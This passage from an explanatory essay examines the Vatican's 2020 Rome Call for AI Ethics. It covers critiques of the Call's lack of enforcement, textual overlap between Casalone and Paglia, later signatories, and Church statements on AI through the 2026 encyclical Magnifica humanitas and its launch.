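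The lack of any measure of compliance is a more serious problem. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Axios that technology companies need binding, detailed policies that hold them accountable. Her institute wanted companies to open their technology to outside researchers and protect whistleblowers. Either measure would have given Casalone's reviewers some of the access they needed. He had called for a "model of monitoring" that would draw on several disciplines, but left others to devise it. Until somebody did, the public could not tell which signatories were trying to comply. The complaint was still being made in 2026, when the head of another papal academy asked of such codes, "who has abided by them?" (USCCB, *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*).

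Kahn gave an example of how little the principles might require of companies. Microsoft had recently won the Pentagon's JEDI contract to run many of the US military's computing tasks, including AI used in warfare. He thought some of this work, such as targeted killing by drone, might conflict with the Vatican's principles. Yet a targeting system could be explainable, reliable and secure, and none of the six principles mentions weapons. Neither company had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services.

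In the companies' defence, both said they had turned down business when a customer's plans made them uncomfortable, and Microsoft had said it would never sell facial recognition for government surveillance. Kelly claimed in his speech that IBM put ethics before profits. If these statements are accurate, the companies were sometimes willing to give up revenue for ethical reasons. But they made those decisions before they signed the Call, so it didn't cause them.

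Casalone warned that consumers could end up subordinate to the interests of a few private actors, who store the traces that people unknowingly leave online and use them to predict and manipulate behaviour. He noted the enormous profits from selling such predictions, and cited Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism. But he did not apply the warning to either company that signed. His main example of abuse involved Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, while he cited Smith on what data is like and on the merits of European law. The warning therefore doesn't answer the charge that Microsoft and IBM gained in reputation by signing. They gained that benefit on the day they signed, whatever they did next, and Paglia had admitted beforehand that a company might only want a seal of approval.

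The Italian technology writer Marco Fioretti came closest to judging the Call by Casalone's own standard. He welcomed the Academy's interest and agreed that large companies should be involved. In Zona-M's *Vatican calls for ethics* (2020), he asked where the other stakeholders had been, since one of the Call's own aims is for "all the needs affected by AI to be represented". Casalone said the signatories came from industry, institutions, politics, science and academia, and that each had undertaken to bring in more. The Academy and the FAO both have reason to care about the poor, but Casalone wanted intermediate bodies because caring about people is different from representing them. No consumer association, trade union or patients' group was among the first signatories.

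## How the Call and Casalone's account of it fared, 2021 to 2026

### Paglia's 2021 article

Paglia's *Tecnologie digitali ed etica*, which appeared in an Italian education journal in early 2021, shares whole paragraphs with Casalone's article, as well as the list of six principles. The table compares four passages in translation.

| Subject | Casalone, 2020 | Paglia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate bodies | People must work so that these bodies represent users' ethical concerns at every stage | Nearly the same sentence, except that people must work to *create* the bodies |
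| Engineers Without Borders | The "younger sister" of Doctors Without Borders; an example of representing users | The same description with a few words changed; an example of dialogue and cooperation |
| Moral education | Commitment to the community even at the expense of one's own interest | The same phrase |
| EU ethics guidelines | A footnote dates them to 2018 | A footnote dates them to 2018 |

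The last two rows are the best evidence that one text depends on the other, or both on a third. Both men made the same addition to the Call's English text on moral education, and both gave the wrong year for the EU guidelines, which are from 2019. Two people writing independently would be unlikely to do both.

None of this settles who wrote what. Casalone published first, so Paglia may have borrowed from him. But Casalone worked in the Academy's scientific section and could have drafted material for Paglia, the Academy's president, or both men could have used an internal paper. Paglia's footnotes don't help much, since they cite Casalone's 2019 commentary on *Humana communitas* and the article both men had signed in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but not the 2020 article.

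Paglia's changes are more interesting than the borrowing. He wrote that people must create intermediate bodies, which implies that suitable ones did not yet exist, and added that how to achieve such aims was still an open question. He also moved the mention of Engineers Without Borders to where it fits better.

Paglia left out Casalone's explanation of what a Call is, but was more openly wary of companies than Casalone. He wanted the Church's principles of justice, solidarity and subsidiarity interpreted precisely enough that a "business ethics" centred on profit could not exploit them. He had signed the Call beside Microsoft and IBM a year earlier, so he evidently saw the danger of ethics washing. He did not supply that interpretation, but he asked questions that would test one. For example, will a patient be able to choose a human nurse and accept some loss of efficiency, or will the health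 system offer only a robot?

### The three strands without the intermediate bodies

Three years after the first signing, La Civiltà Cattolica (2023) still explained the Call through ethics, education and law, and credited Casalone with this division. The article also repeated, without naming him, his two sentences saying that it is not enough to educate end users or to rely on the moral sense of researchers and programmers.

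In 2020 the next sentence had called for intermediate bodies. The 2023 article dropped it and turned to governments. It described growing demands from scientists, trade unions, civil society and technology companies themselves for governments to intervene, and pointed to the European Union's draft regulation on AI, then well advanced. Law had always been one of Casalone's three strands, so this changed the emphasis of his argument without contradicting it, but his own journal's summary now left out his most original practical proposal.

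The editors also asked ChatGPT, which had been available to the public for only a few weeks, whether it exercised discernment before answering. It replied that it had no conscience, could not judge good and evil, and had no real intentions. Casalone had written much the same about machines in 2020, but the reply is poor evidence that he was right, because a chatbot's description of itself depends on its training.

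### Casalone on companion robots and trust

Casalone returned to AI in his interview with Otheo, a Belgian magazine. The interview is undated, but he discussed the Academy's 2024 glossary on end-of-life care as a recent publication, and the text was online by November 2025. He had recently made a working visit to Japan with the Academy. The visit may have been connected with the Call's signing in Hiroshima in 2024, though he didn't mention the Call.

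In Japan he had learned about robots that talk with lonely old people. His first reaction was that Christians should ask for more human and physical contact. But he accepted that the robots had an effect and that the conversations were real. He pointed out that people talk to their pets, and that parents give children a tablet or put them in front of the television to get time for other things. He concluded that robots may supplement human company but must not replace it.

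This rule is sensible but hard to apply. If a care home buys a robot and its staff then spend ten minutes less each day with every resident, the residents have less human contact, even though the robot has not replaced it altogether. The six principles would not help much, because the robot could still be explainable, unbiased, reliable and secure. An inspector would have to look at staffing and visits as well as the machine, which is the kind of review Casalone called for in 2020.

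His other worry was that AI could erode the trust people need in objects, institutions and one another, because it gives the impression that it can uncover every detail of a situation. People might surrender blindly to the technology, he said, while becoming suspicious of everything and everyone else. A parent who can track a child's phone all day, for instance, may find it harder to take the child's word.

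In 2020, by contrast, John Kelly of IBM had hoped that ethical commitments would lead society to trust AI more. His view is compatible with Casalone's if people trust AI only as far as it deserves. But Casalone's worry would remain even if every system were trustworthy, because a parent with an accurate tracking app has more reason to rely on it and less reason to ask the child.

### More signatories, little evidence of change

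Casalone reported in La Civiltà Cattolica that the first signatories had promised to bring in more. This is the easiest of their commitments to check, and they kept it. A group of universities joined in 2022.

On 10 January 2023, Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed the Call at the Vatican, together with Paglia. According to La Civiltà Cattolica, Paglia expected the other major world religions to sign in Japan that summer. The signing took place in Hiroshima in 2024, and the network-equipment company Cisco joined the same year.

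A university that signs can act on the education strand by changing its courses. Religious leaders can support Casalone's belief that people of different traditions can agree on common standards, but most of them don't design or sell AI, so the six principles have little direct bearing on their work. Of the newcomers named here, Cisco has the products that the principles most obviously cover. None of them fills the role Casalone wanted intermediate bodies to play, since neither a rabbi nor a university represents people whom a hiring program has rejected.

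When Francis received the religious signatories, he said it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about an asylum seeker's life and fate to an algorithm. His example shows another gap in the six principles, which do not require human oversight. An immigration office could use a program that met all six and still let it make the final decision.

It is much harder to tell whether the Call changed what Microsoft or IBM did. A later decision by Microsoft that fits the Call could just as well have come from the company's own, older principles. Good evidence would be records from the time showing that the Call was one reason a company withdrew or redesigned a product, or refused a sale. Confirmation from an outside auditor would strengthen that evidence.

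Paglia's 2021 article reports that large American companies had praised the principles, but gives no example of one changing a product to meet them. The 2023 article in La Civiltà Cattolica mentions Microsoft's investment in the "metaverse", which it puts at 70 billion dollars, but no action that the company took because of the Call. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because neither author set out to audit the signatories. The Call's supporters pointed to new signatures and to the breadth of agreement, and the two articles suggest that changes in company behaviour were not their main evidence of success.

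### The Church's position in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI from two of its departments. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the note examined AI's effects on education, health care, work and war, and warned against lethal autonomous weapons. It also applied subsidiarity to the governance of AI, calling for regulatory decisions at several levels of society. Casalone's idea of intermediate bodies reflects similar thinking, although a regional regulator differs from a patients' association. The Call's six principles do not cover autonomous weapons.

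Francis died that April. His successor, Leo XIV, told the Pontifical Academy of Theology in September 2025 that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI was not enough. He wanted ethics to rest on an account of what a human being is. This is in slight tension with the method behind the Call. Casalone had valued human rights because people could agree on them without first agreeing on their foundations. The two positions are compatible if Catholics keep their own foundations while signing a text that others can sign for different reasons, and Casalone never suggested that Catholics should do anything else.

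Bishop Antonio Staglianò, the president of that academy, went further on 18 May 2026. He told reporters that a set of ethical guidelines was "a cold code of regulations", hard to enforce, and that profit-driven technology giants would manipulate and bypass it. He said the human heart had to change, through a "true great political and social revolution". He did not name the Rome Call in the remarks USCCB reported, but they apply to it because it is a set of ethical guidelines and has even fewer means of enforcement than a regulation.

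His diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy, because although a company can sign a code and ignore it, a change of heart is at least as hard for an outsider to check. Staglianò's academy had not given up on companies. It had just set up an "observatory" on digital technology and the environment, whose organisers wanted to build ties with firms that showed "a certain sensitivity". At the launch, a manager from the technology company NTT Data said that safeguards must start at the design stage, which was also Casalone's view.

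The observatory also promised to amplify the voices of local farmers and Indigenous peoples. Daniela Alba, who works on social justice and ecology for the Jesuits, said these groups had a voice but others had silenced them. If the observatory gives them a real part in judging technology, it will come closer to Casalone's idea of representation than his own example of an engineers' association did.

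Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), one of the most authoritative kinds of papal document, followed on 25 May 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the encyclical's concerns included the conditions of workers and limits on technology companies' power over vast computing resources. Casalone had warned in 2020 about a few private actors controlling data, but the Call's six principles do not mention concentrated ownership, so a company could follow all of them and still own most of the world's computing capacity.

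Pope Leo's first encyclical probably does not replace the Rome Call, although The Next Web's *Pope Leo's first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* says that it "formally supersedes" the Call. An encyclical is a pope's teaching, whereas the Call is a promise that companies, governments and religious leaders have made to one another. On Casalone's account the Call belongs to all of them, so a pope could withdraw the Academy's support but could not release Microsoft from its commitment.

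The Academy still treated the Call as current. On the day of the encyclical's release, its president, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today". He said that AI can be a valuable aid but cannot decide by itself what is right or human, and that this responsibility remains with people. Casalone had argued the same in 2020. The debate of 2026 confirms the importance of the questions the Call raised, but Pegoraro offered no evidence that signing it had worked.

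Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026) records that he was speaking at a conference the Academy had organised with the Central Mediterranean branch of the consulting firm Deloitte. The Academy was clearly still willing to work with companies. Deloitte's regional chief executive spoke in the opening session, as did Qu Dongyu, who had signed the Call for the FAO six years earlier.

### A company speaker at the encyclical's launch

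Leo presented the encyclical in person, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also spoke. Olah described the pressures on companies like his, including geopolitics, human pride and ambition, and competition to stay at the frontier of research. He asked for people outside those pressures "to be our earnest, thoughtful, critics", the National Catholic Reporter (2026) wrote. An unnamed source involved in the Church's contacts with the industry told the same newspaper that the encyclical was the result of ten years of dialogue. That would mean the dialogue began in about 2016, which matches Benanti's recollection.

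The invitation annoyed some Catholics. Zambrano (2026), in *Il Papa e il miliardario ateo* ("The Pope and the atheist billionaire"), asked where dialogue ended and marketing began. He compared the scene to Leo XIII presenting his encyclical on labour beside the arms manufacturer Krupp, or Paul VI presenting *Humanae vitae* beside the makers of the contraceptive pill. He feared some bishops would think that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was a little more Catholic than its rivals. Paglia had admitted a similar worry before the Call was signed.

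Zambrano allowed that the organisers of a conference or seminar might, with caution, invite people who have an interest in the matter. By that standard the Deloitte conference was acceptable, but the encyclical's launch was not. The Rome Call's signing is harder to judge. It closed an academic assembly, but the companies both spoke there and signed a shared text with the Academy. Signing gave them a more lasting association with the Church than speaking at one event would have.

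He also pointed out that Anthropic had announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, while Leo was asking for AI to be "disarmed". But he added that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed using AI in autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Kahn had raised a similar problem about Microsoft's Pentagon contract on the day the Call was signed, and the six principles would not settle either case.

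Olah leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. In his speech, as Zambrano quoted it, he said his team kept finding mysterious and even disturbing things, including structures that mirror findings from human neuroscience and evidence of introspection. He said he did not know what this meant. Casalone had written in 2020 that a machine is not aware of itself and does not make moral decisions. Evidence of introspection falls well short of showing that a machine has a conscience, but it makes the claim that machines lack self-awareness less obvious than it seemed when Casalone wrote it. The Call's principle of transparency is also still far from fulfilled if a researcher whose job is to explain these systems finds parts of them mysterious.
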